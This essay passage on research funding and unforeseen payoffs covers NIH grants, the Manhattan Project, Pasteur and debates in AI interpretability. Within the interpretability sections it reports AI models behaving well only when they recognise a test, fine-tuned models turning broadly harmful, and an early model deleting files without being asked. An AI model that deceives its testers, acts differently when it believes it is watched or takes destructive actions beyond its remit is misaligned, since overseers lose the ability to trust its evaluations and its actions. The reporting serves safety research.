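By this measure, 70 per cent of papers had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40 per cent of a paper's categories were unexpected. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, so the researchers also grouped the categories into 32 clusters, which reduced the figures to 58 and 33 per cent. Allowing for the program's tendency to add wrong labels lowered the share of papers with an unexpected category from 70 to 66 per cent without clustering, and from 58 to 55 per cent with it.

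Still, only 13 per cent of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11 per cent after clustering. Research often spreads beyond its stated subject but rarely leaves it altogether, so both sides of the old argument between Bush and Kilgore can find support in these results, as Aslan and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also compared more and less applied grants, adjusting for differences such as their size and how many categories they had.

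| Kind of grant | Chance that a paper has any unexpected category | Share of a paper's categories that are unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-oriented | No clear difference | About 3 percentage points lower |
| Clinical | About 3 points higher | About 1 point lower |
| Answering a targeted NIH call | About 4 points higher | About 3.5 points higher |

These figures, which use the original categories, give some support to the idea that less applied research strays further, but the differences are small. The result for targeted calls points the other way, even though the NIH sets aside money in these calls for a narrowly defined subject and one might expect the resulting papers to stay closer to it.

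The additional surprises may come from which scientists and projects receive targeted grants, rather than from the narrow target itself. *The Elasticity of Science*, which examined how scientists respond to targeted NIH funding, suggests that such grants may attract more productive scientists. Aslan and colleagues add that NIH officials sometimes use targeted calls to support unusual work that ordinary peer review would penalise. The figures are still evidence against the simple claim that targeting prevents surprises.

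### Why an unexpected category is not yet a discovery

A new category shows that the subject of the research changed or broadened, but not that anyone found something valuable, or even that the scientists were surprised. A grant summary has room for only part of a plan, so, as Aslan and colleagues point out, the researchers or others in the field may have expected a result that the summary did not mention.

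Scientists can also change subject for reasons other than a discovery. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers. Several mentioned institutions moving malaria researchers onto COVID-19. A paper on COVID-19 from a malaria grant would count as unexpected, but the cause would be a pandemic and a managerial decision. Almost all the researchers mentioned serendipity, and several said failed experiments had led to it. Many of those who changed direction could do so because their funding gave them some protected freedom. With so few interviews, the study cannot show how common each reason is.

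Aslan and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they looked only at the most cited 10, 5 or 1 per cent of papers. This makes it less likely that scientists stray from their subject mainly in unimportant work. But influence among scientists differs from practical value, and the researchers excluded grants that produced no papers. Their figures therefore do not provide the success rate needed to support the frequency premise.

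Patents offer some evidence closer to practical use. Aslan and colleagues cite an estimate by Azoulay and others that more than half of the private patents resulting from NIH funding were outside the original disease area. This counts against the target premise for a funder concerned with a single disease.

### Planned impacts in Britain

British universities have to report the effects of their research outside academia in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that influences their funding. Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023), in *How unpredictable is research impact?*, used these reports to test whether researchers had foreseen the effects. They linked impact cases to the grants behind them, which produced 2,194 pairs. For 209 of these, they compared the impact described in the grant application with the impact the university later claimed, and found that the two matched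 in 76 per cent of the 209.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the unforeseeability premise than it first appears, because it starts with successes, as Project Hindsight and TRACES did. Promises that came to nothing, like most of the 101 medical promises, would not appear in it.

The match was also fairly broad. Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?* gives lower figures by funder, apparently for how often the application and the later case named the same beneficiaries. These were 61 per cent for the arts and humanities and only 27 per cent for the life sciences. Predicting that research will affect farming is easier than predicting which farmers will use it, and much easier than predicting how they will use it.

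Selection into the REF may also favour planned impacts. Universities choose which cases to submit, and they need evidence that links a benefit to their own research. Researchers who planned to work with a hospital probably know what it did with the results and can ask it for a letter, but a university may never hear about it if a foreign company finds an unexpected use for a paper ten years later. *Research impact*, a review of ways to assess impact, adds that cases in the 2014 exercise had to follow a linear structure, with research from 1993 to 2013 and impact between 2008 and 2013, so a benefit that took 30 years could not qualify.

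Matching cases to grants also filters the sample. In *Understanding the funding characteristics of research impact*, an automated method linked only 21 per cent of the published 2014 cases to a specific grant. When the researchers read 100 of the remaining cases, they found some grant funding behind 93 of them. Even so, impacts with a clear trail back to a grant may differ from those without one.

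An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose that British research produced 100 impacts, of which researchers had foreseen half. If universities submitted 30 of the foreseen impacts but only 10 of the unforeseen ones, 75 per cent of the cases that assessors saw would be foreseen impacts. Nobody knows the real submission rates. In an earlier version of the study, Yaqub and colleagues warned that the REF may be excluding unpredicted and indirect impacts, and that giving impact more weight could make this worse.

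The American and British results are compatible even without this bias. Aslan and colleagues counted a paper as unexpected if even one of its categories was new. The British researchers asked whether an eventual benefit broadly matched the one in the application. A cancer grant could produce a paper on cancer and genetics, then help cancer patients as intended. Aslan and colleagues would count the paper as unexpected, while the British researchers would count the benefit as planned.

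The British mismatches also bear on the exclusion premise. In about 50 of the 209 pairs, the applicants described one impact and the university later claimed another. These applicants had won their grants, so having to describe an impact had not excluded them. Like Pfizer, they succeeded even though they had predicted a different impact. Researchers who could not describe any impact might have fared worse, but the comparison does not include them.

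### A surprise in alignment research

Alignment researchers have also found results that their training data gave them little reason to expect. Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on a narrower set of examples in which an AI assistant supplied computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and other harmful answers to general prompts. Betley and co-authors called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

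For comparison, they also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither caused the wider bad behaviour, so the purpose of the flawed code seems to have mattered. One possible explanation is that a model trained to supply bad code without an innocent reason learns to act like a harmful assistant more generally. The follow-up study instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

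A demand for an impact story would probably not have prevented this research. Developers fine-tune models for many purposes, and some of their training data will contain mistakes. A researcher could therefore easily justify studying how flawed code affects a model without predicting the wider effect. The finding is also about alignment itself, rather than a payoff from research in another field.

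As in the Viagra trials, somebody had to look beyond the intended result. A team that tested only the models' code would have missed the change in their other answers. An alignment funder can make such findings more likely within a directed project by paying for tests of behaviour the project was not meant to affect.

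## What do deadline-driven programmes owe to earlier basic research?

Directed programmes can make discoveries, but they start from knowledge that others have produced. The usual model for a programme with a deadline is the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War*, note that supporters of the Apollo Moon landings and of the American "war on cancer" both appealed to it. The bomb and the Moon landing each took less than a decade, but the war on cancer did not produce a general cure. A common explanation is that a deadline works once scientists know the principles that govern the problem. If so, basic research has to come first, after which money and urgency are enough to finish the work.

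### The physics before the bomb

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. When a lithium nucleus absorbed a proton, it broke into two helium nuclei. The *Introduction* to the Smyth Report, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives the figures. The total mass fell from 8.0241 atomic units to 8.0056, a loss of 0.0185 units. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², that much mass should turn into 27.6 millionths of an erg, a small unit of energy, and the helium nuclei carried 27.2 millionths.

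Physicists had confirmed where atomic energy comes from, but they couldn't use it because their experiments always consumed far more energy than they released. They needed a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off others, as burning coal ignites the coal beside it.

Enrico Fermi's group began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and for several years nobody correctly explained the results. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published proof that the products included barium, a much lighter element. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process physicists soon called fission. Four American laboratories confirmed it within weeks, and by December physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on it.

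By June 1940 physicists knew that each fission released between one and three neutrons on average, enough to make a chain reaction possible in principle. They knew that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a rare isotope, but not uranium-238, the common one. They also expected uranium-238 to absorb neutrons and turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that would probably split easily.

Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* lists the main questions still open that summer: whether any arrangement could sustain a chain reaction, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether the project could get enough sufficiently pure material, including the moderator, which slows the neutrons down. Physicists could investigate each question by experiment, so they had an honest impact story and could say clearly what they didn't yet know.

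Some early estimates of when atomic bombs would be ready were close. Before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". Another declassified estimate, held by the National Security Archive, predicted a significant number of bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945.

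The premise that payoffs can't be foreseen is therefore false for the weapons research and only partly true for the uranium experiments of the 1930s. According to the *Introduction*, people already talked a good deal about atomic power and sometimes about atomic bombs, but nobody before 1939 could have described how fission would make them possible.

### What the deadline changed

Vannevar Bush's wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), managed the fission research until May 1943, when the army's Manhattan Project took it over. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD's leaders at first disagreed about whether fission had any military relevance. An independent committee of physicists recommended a much stronger effort, but warned that useful results would probably take years.

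By May 1942 researchers had five promising ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and two made plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so the scientific leaders proposed pilot plants for all five. They later abandoned two of the methods. This was expensive, but it greatly improved the odds of having a bomb in time. If each method independently had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 92 per cent. (The 40 per cent is invented.)

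The project also built factories before it had finished the science. FAS's *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter from the official history of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says that in April 1943 nobody had yet measured how many neutrons plutonium releases when it splits. If it released too few, it would have been useless for a bomb. In July physicists made the measurement on an almost invisible speck of plutonium, and the number was slightly higher than for uranium-235. By then the project had already decided to build a plutonium production reactor at Hanford, a decision that could have waited for the measurement if there had been more time.

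### How plutonium-240 forced a new design

The laboratory first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, forming a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. But a stray neutron could start the reaction too early, and the pieces would melt before they came together. The plutonium therefore had to release very few neutrons of its own.

One source of stray neutrons was impurities, which the chemists set out to remove. Another was spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit. Emilio Segrè and his students measured its rate in a cabin near the laboratory. Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb* says Segrè worked there for a year with very small amounts of plutonium made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. The rate they measured was low enough for the gun design.

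Meanwhile, other physicists were measuring how uranium-235 reacts to slow neutrons. They wanted the figures for a uranium hydride bomb, a design the laboratory later gave up. The results implied that nuclei sometimes capture a neutron without splitting. When plutonium-239 does this, it becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium made in a reactor is exposed to far more neutrons than plutonium made in a cyclotron, so it would contain more plutonium-240. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had also warned of this, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

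In the summer of 1944 the first plutonium from the experimental reactor at Clinton, Tennessee, reached Los Alamos. It contained plutonium-240, which often fissions spontaneously. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet Little Boy and spontaneous fission*, argues that physicists expected the high fission rate and were surprised only by the amount of plutonium-240. The Los Alamos history describes the high rate less definitely, as a fear that the samples confirmed.

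A faster gun could not solve the problem. If the plutonium releases five times as many stray neutrons, the pieces have to come together in a fifth of the time. A gun's weight rises with the square of the speed it produces, so a gun five times as fast would weigh 25 times as much. The planned gun, at 3,000 feet per second, was already near the limit of ordinary gun design, and it had to fit inside an aircraft. Separating out the plutonium-240 would have required another large plant, which the laboratory did not have time to build.

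On 17 July 1944 the project gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides, bringing the material together much faster than a gun could. Implosion had begun as a backup, and the laboratory had made it a higher priority in October 1943 after calculations showed how much a strong implosion could compress solid metal. OSTI's *Implosion necessity* reports that by March 1944 the bomb designers had built full-size models for both methods and begun testing them with B-29 bombers. The laboratory also had IBM calculating machines, ordered for a different problem, that could handle the difficult mathematics of implosion. The Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb both used implosion.

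The project thus did a good deal of its own fundamental physics on plutonium, which nobody had been able to study before the war. It needed the results for the bomb, so the work would have met a demand for an impact story. The physicists who measured uranium for the hydride bomb had an impact story that turned out to be wrong, yet their results helped reveal the most serious flaw in the main design. The deadline did limit what the project's scientists could learn. According to the Los Alamos history, the metallurgists had no time for a properly scientific study of plutonium because the project needed usable methods.

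### The rest of the wartime research

Fission was only part of OSRD's work. The agency spent over $536 million on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts. Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. He preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets, for example, because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready. James Conant, one of his senior colleagues, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. He was not hostile to it, and Mazuzan notes that he became the first chairman of the National Science Foundation's board.

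OSRD left researchers a good deal of freedom. Its contracts described the objective only in general terms. Many ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. In effect, applicants needed a short impact story but not a detailed plan.

The table compares four of its projects, using figures from Gross and Sampat.

| Project | Known beforehand | Still missing | Result by the end of the war |
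|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | How to send, reflect and receive radio waves | Good equipment for very high frequencies | The military had bought over $3 billion of radar |
| Natural penicillin | A mould makes a substance that stops bacteria growing | A way to produce it in bulk | Monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion |
| Synthetic penicillin | The same drug | Its molecular structure and a way to build it | No practical process |
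| New malaria drugs | Quinine and atabrine worked but had side effects | A better drug | Chloroquine, which came too late for the war |

The two wartime penicillin projects are the best evidence that a deadline works only when the necessary science exists. One project had to scale up a known process for making natural penicillin, while the other had to work out the drug's unknown structure in order to synthesise it. By June 1945, manufacturers were making enough natural penicillin to treat about 650,000 people a month, assuming about a million units per patient. Some chemists had promised a synthetic version within months, but they failed, partly because they lacked the necessary knowledge. British and American researchers also shared too little information, and the chemists had trouble getting enough penicillin for their tests. Their findings helped others develop new penicillins in the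 1950s.

The malaria project tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but soldiers took atabrine, a drug that had been on sale before the war. Researchers only had to show that it was safe and effective, which they did in 1943. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

Gross and Sampat warn that much of the evidence comes from people who worked in the programme and had their own views on science policy. Conant and Bush, for example, both wanted public money for basic research after the war, which gave them a reason to emphasise how much the wartime projects owed to earlier basic research.

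### Apollo

In 1961 President Kennedy called for a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Engineers could calculate a route to the Moon before anyone had built a rocket that could get there, using the laws of motion and gravitation that Isaac Newton had published in 1687.

*Mission-Oriented R & D and the Advancement of Technology* (Robbins, Kelley and Elliott, 1972) found that existing knowledge was more or less adequate for some of NASA's needs, but that in other areas NASA had to advance the technology itself. One of the largest engineering gaps was in insulation for very cold fuels. The Saturn rockets that carried the Apollo astronauts used liquid hydrogen at about −253°C. Physicists had long understood how heat travels, and James Dewar had tried vacuum flasks and reflecting walls in the late nineteenth century. But NASA had to insulate huge tanks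 with a light material that would not crack in the cold. Its contractors developed foams that they could apply directly to the tanks, measured how the materials behaved, and devised new ways to test them.

This was research, and some of it produced new data, but it did not require a new theory of heat. The deadline mostly affected the scale of the effort. At one time NASA used nearly a third of the country's output of high-purity liquid hydrogen, which had hardly been available in bulk a decade earlier. NASA paid for the study by Robbins and colleagues, who warned that their examples were not a representative sample. The examples also came from the whole agency, not only Apollo, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the Moon programme was engineering.

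### The war on cancer

The American government greatly increased spending on cancer research in the 1970s, and some supporters hoped for a cure within a few years. But biologists did not yet know how a normal cell becomes a cancer cell. Many suspected that viruses caused a large share of human cancers, which would have made vaccines a promising approach.

Viruses cause some human cancers, but research on them mattered more because it led biologists to conclude that damage to a patient's own genes could cause cancer without any virus. Retroviruses copy their RNA into the DNA of the cells they infect, and some cause tumours in animals. Biologists found that the cancer-causing genes in these viruses, called oncogenes, were altered versions of genes that healthy cells already have. Companies later developed drugs against some of the proteins made by patients' damaged genes. Knowledge of retroviruses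 also helped researchers identify HIV.

These results were valuable, but they were not the quick cure that supporters had hoped for. It is hard to say how many would have come without the campaign, because scientists were already studying retroviruses when it began. The goal was also much less definite than Apollo's, and researchers might have failed to reach it even with a better understanding of biology. One successful landing was enough to meet Kennedy's goal, whereas cancer is many diseases, and a treatment that cures one may do nothing for another.

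### Does the rule hold?

A deadline seems to work better when scientists already know the governing principles, but it is hard to say what counts as knowing them. If a government had ordered an atomic bomb in 1937, its physicists would have known Einstein's equation and the lithium experiment that confirmed it, but they would have had no idea that uranium could split. Fission could be counted as a governing principle they lacked, but people can name a missing principle after any failure, and that does not help a funder judge beforehand whether scientists know enough.

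A more useful test is whether experts can list the main remaining questions and say what experiments would answer them. Physicists could do this for the bomb in 1940, but cancer researchers in the early 1970s could not. The test is imperfect, because the chemists who tried to make synthetic penicillin also knew what they had to find out. The Smyth Report says that "all the prerequisites to a serious attack" on the bomb problem were available by 1940, but it was written in 1945, after the project had succeeded. It also says that equally able physicists often made conflicting predictions in 1940.

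Known principles do not guarantee that a programme will succeed. German physicists had access to the same published work on fission as the Americans and also had a war to win, but Germany did not build a bomb. It put far less money and labour into the attempt, so its failure mainly shows that knowledge does not replace resources. Sometimes knowledge and funding together are not enough. By 1945 most physicists accepted Hans Bethe's theory of how nuclear fusion heats the sun, but decades of well-funded research have still not produced a commercial fusion power station.

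They are not always necessary either. The malaria researchers found chloroquine largely by testing one compound after another, without fully understanding how such drugs work. This is practical only when tests are fairly cheap and successes are easy to recognise.

The sample is also biased towards successes, just as the famous cases of free research are. A government has little reason to publicise a secret programme that produced nothing. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) leave open whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from.

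Gross and Sampat think the wartime model suits urgent problems, especially when researchers can work closely with the people who will use the results. OSRD's main customer was the military, which could say what it needed, test the equipment and order its use. The model fits climate change less well, because private firms and households worldwide would have to adopt the solutions. They think OSRD would have been a better guide than the Manhattan Project for the pandemic, because Operation Warp Speed dealt only with vaccines and left many other problems without central direction.

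The deadline also shortened only the final stage of the work. The lag from the published discovery of fission to the Trinity test was six and a half years, shorter than any lag in the earlier table, but the lag from Einstein's equation was 40 years. A government can speed up the final stage once it knows what it needs, but only if it has already paid for the earlier research. Gross and Sampat think the most important open question is whether there is a reliable way to choose, in normal times, which fields to fund in preparation for unpredictable emergencies.

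## Can research aim at understanding and use at once?

The linear model puts basic research at one end of a line and applied research at the other, so a project that moves towards use has to move away from understanding. In "Pasteur's Quadrant" (1997), Donald Stokes instead asked two separate questions, whether the researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they consider the use of their work. The answers give a grid with four cells.

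| | Researchers do not consider use | Researchers consider use |
|---|---|---|
| **Research seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Research does not seek it** | Field guides to birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Bohr wanted to know what atoms are like inside and had no product in mind. Edison wanted lighting he could sell, and discouraged his staff from pursuing the scientific questions that came up. In the early 1880s he noticed a current crossing the vacuum inside his light bulbs. He patented a device that used it but never worked out the cause, and other people later used the same effect to build the vacuum tube. People who compile bird guides record particular facts carefully, without pursuing a general theory or a practical problem.

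### Pasteur and the sour vats

In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille named Bigo asked Pasteur, then a chemistry professor there, why some of his vats of beet juice turned sour instead of producing alcohol. Under the microscope, Pasteur saw round yeast cells in the healthy vats. The sour ones contained lactic acid and much smaller, rod-shaped organisms.

These observations bore on the fundamental question of what causes fermentation. The German chemist Justus von Liebig held that it was a purely chemical breakdown, set off by decaying matter. Pasteur tested this by putting a trace of yeast into water with pure sugar, an ammonium salt and minerals from burnt yeast. The mixture had almost none of the decaying protein that Liebig's theory required, but the yeast multiplied and the sugar fermented. Pasteur concluded that fermentation was the work of living organisms, and that different organisms made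 different products.

Manufacturers could act on the same conclusion by supplying the right organism and keeping the others out. In the 1860s Pasteur showed that gentle heating killed the microbes that spoil wine, a process now called pasteurisation. His theory was partly wrong, as Buchner later showed with a yeast extract, but the practical advice still worked.

### Objections to the grid

Stokes's grid sorts research partly by motive, and motives are hard to observe. Pasteur had another reason to study fermentation, because one of its by-products, amyl alcohol, rotates polarised light, and he had spent years on molecules with that property. Historians can therefore argue about whether he took up the subject to help Bigo or to develop his own theory. Published papers may not settle such questions, as Karikó's 2005 paper on inflammation shows. A researcher and a funder can also have different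 motives for the same project.

Motives also change. Pasteur went from studying Bigo's vats to a dispute about whether life can arise from non-living matter, and then to studying spoiled wine, so a funder who classified his work in 1857 would have had to keep reclassifying it.

Classifying a project correctly doesn't settle whether to fund it. The wartime chemists who failed to synthesise penicillin belong in the same cell of the grid as Pasteur. The grid doesn't estimate a project's chance of success, its value or its cost. It only removes one bad reason for rejecting a project, the belief that research aimed at a use cannot be fundamental.

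### A problem without a path

Stokes's grid helps with impact stories because it separates the problem a project serves from the route to a solution. In 1856 Pasteur could have told a funder that vats were turning sour, manufacturers were losing money and nobody knew why, but not that microbes were to blame or that heating would help. A funder who asked only for the problem would have supported him, while one who asked for every step towards a solution would have turned him away or encouraged him to make up steps he didn't know.

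The weaker demand has a drawback too, since almost anyone can meet it. A mathematician can add a sentence about secure communication to any grant application in number theory. A funder could also ask what understanding the subject would let people do that they cannot do now. Pasteur had a good answer, because manufacturers already had vats, sugar and yeast but lacked an explanation of the failures.

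### Ngo's definition of alignment research

People usually call work "alignment research" if it makes AI systems safer and "capabilities research" if it makes them more capable. In "Defining alignment research", Richard Ngo argues that this distinction fails because the same work often does both. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo proposes two other criteria, intended to classify research without relying on motives or predicted benefits.

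Ngo emphasises two features of alignment research. The first is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning researchers try to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers worry about serious misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to detect it. The second is a scientific approach, which means trying to understand how systems work instead of only making them work. Ngo especially values research on what happens inside a model, and he compares machine learning today with psychology in the 1950s, when many researchers studied only behaviour.

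His examples form a grid of their own.

| | Average case | Intermediate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (building larger models) | Training on human ratings | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors |
| **Science of behaviour** | Study of training algorithms | Helping people judge work they cannot easily check | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) |
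| **Science of cognition** | Finding human concepts in a network | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's internal mechanisms) | Agent foundations |

Ngo calls work near the bottom right "alignment research" and work near the top left "capabilities research". He thinks most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance only on narrow tasks.

Ngo's criterion of a scientific approach closely matches Stokes's question about understanding. His other criterion, a focus on worst cases, partly covers the question about use, since it points researchers towards the failures that matter most for safety. But a reader can judge that focus from the research itself, without knowing the researchers' motives. Research can also score highly on both of Ngo's criteria and still be a long way from any use, as agent foundations does despite its distance from practical programming.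 In the discussion, Ngo agreed that feasibility should count as well.

One commenter wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's goals instead. On that definition, someone who only wants to know how neural networks work is doing basic science, not alignment research. Ngo objected that one could then read everything by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, without learning whether he was an alignment researcher. He would rather see an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by networks than someone who cares about safety but finds networks dull, because he thinks intrinsic interest is one of the best predictors of breakthroughs. He cites Darwin and Newton, again examples chosen for their success. Another commenter would make the opposite choice, arguing that researchers achieve more for safety when they try to be useful, but conceded that such researchers build on work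 by people who had no use in mind.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have had the same argument about their own field. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now directs its work toward a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, and measures its progress with a proxy task, a test on today's models.

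The main example comes from Anthropic. When its researchers ran their existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to partly repair a safety test. Subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind, which mentions this possibility, thinks it unlikely.

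The best reason for this approach is that researchers easily fool themselves. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving a technique called sparse autoencoders, as measured by a technical score, and later found it could not say what a better score was good for. Testing the technique on a real problem would have exposed this sooner.

Google DeepMind still allows for curiosity. A researcher may explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, in a setting likely to matter for future systems, and only then has to find a task that confirms the insight. The task need not have been part of the original plan. This is less strict than requiring researchers to justify the work before they start, because they have to explain its value only after a short trial, when there is something to judge.

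One of the team's own examples, though, suggests that two weeks may be too short. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a pattern of activity associated with the model's usual persona, which suggested a way to make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind advises extending a trial no more than once, so a strict supervisor might have stopped this project. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

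In the comments on the post, Ngo objected more broadly that researchers can hardly ever give an impact story for the greatest discoveries before making them. One reply was that most progress comes from small practical steps. Another was that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the largest discoveries and wants some of the field to do it. But it thinks the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. The team admits finding this balance hard to measure.

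### The case for ambitious interpretability

Days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason he gives is that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, since a scheming model and an honest one can give the same answers. The other is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from today's, so researchers need knowledge that carries over. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail than someone who has only seen it pass tests on current models.

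The point about future systems is stronger because it applies to the proxy tasks themselves. A commenter added that developers who use a partial signal of bad intentions to correct a model may teach it to hide that signal. Researchers who understood the mechanism could fix the cause instead.

Gao also wants empirical tests, but of the explanation itself. For example, researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs as well. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the improvement,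 because they trained special models with few connections instead of explaining an ordinary one. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

He concedes that full understanding may be impossible. One critic of the essay thinks it is, because a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any part left unexamined could invalidate the explanation. If the critic is right, the ambitious programme could produce only partial explanations, and would look much more like the pragmatic one.

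Both programmes belong in Pasteur's cell of Stokes's grid, since each seeks to understand neural networks in order to make AI safe. Their members disagree about how soon that understanding should have to be shown to help with a practical task, and about how much researchers can learn about later models by studying today's.

### Reading the words a model does not say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose result both sides could use. They looked for a model's counterpart to the thoughts people can put into words. Neuroscientists have proposed that such thoughts enter a "global workspace" in the brain, which many separate processes can access.

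A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the list *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would alter the list at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, *t*′. They then averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

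Multiplying a list from the middle of the model by *J* and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. The top words are those the model is generally disposed to output, now or later. Averaging matters because a change may make a word more likely in a single text for reasons specific to that text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the patterns built from a few of its word directions the J-space.

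These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but they affect its reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space altogether, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

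The lens also has uses in safety testing. During some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had not written, and removing the patterns corresponding to those words sometimes brought out bad behaviour. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, reviewed the work in the same commentary. The evidence persuaded him that models have a kind of working memory, but he was only "somewhat persuaded" that the lens is useful in practice. He expects it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, many of them wrong, and doubts it can confirm which are right. Removing the pattern for a word may simply stop the model from writing that word, which changes what it writes next. His group reproduced some of the main results on another company's model,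 Qwen 3.6 27B, but could not reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the group made mistakes or because the model was weaker. Even so, he wanted to try the lens on Google's Gemini models.

Supporters of ambitious research can point out that work on a broad question about how models reason produced a tool that a leading pragmatist wants to use. Pragmatists can answer that the researchers studied a working commercial model, explained only a small part of it and tested the tool on safety problems. The result does little for the goal of complete understanding, but it suggests what an honest impact story for this kind of work can include. Gurnee and his colleagues could have told a funder that safety testers need to know what a model represents but leaves out of its output, but they could not have promised that patterns chosen only because the model can put them into words would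 also carry its intermediate reasoning, which they describe as surprising.

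## Which AI research done for other reasons later served safety?

Interpretability researchers took several of their main ideas from people who were not thinking about safety. These cases are a more direct test of the argument from unforeseen payoffs than lasers or vaccines, because the payoff was in alignment itself.

### Directions that stand for concepts

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google published word2vec, a fast way to turn each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, for use in translation and other language software. A small network learned the numbers by predicting which words appear near each other, so words with similar uses got similar vectors. Researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to the vector for "queen". Each vector is a point in space, and roughly the same step leads from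 "man" to "woman" as from "king" to "queen". The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the usual procedure excludes the three input words from the possible answers.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed that larger networks also represent concepts as directions in their internal activity, and cited word vectors as evidence. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing a model's activity on texts that involve the concept with its activity on texts that don't, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests. They can then add the direction to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model runs, which is called steering.

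In April 2026 Anthropic described a safety use in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model sometimes did destructive things, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, then steered the model as it continued them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage. Steering towards frustration, or towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Making a model calmer might therefore make it less safe.

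### From vision to language models

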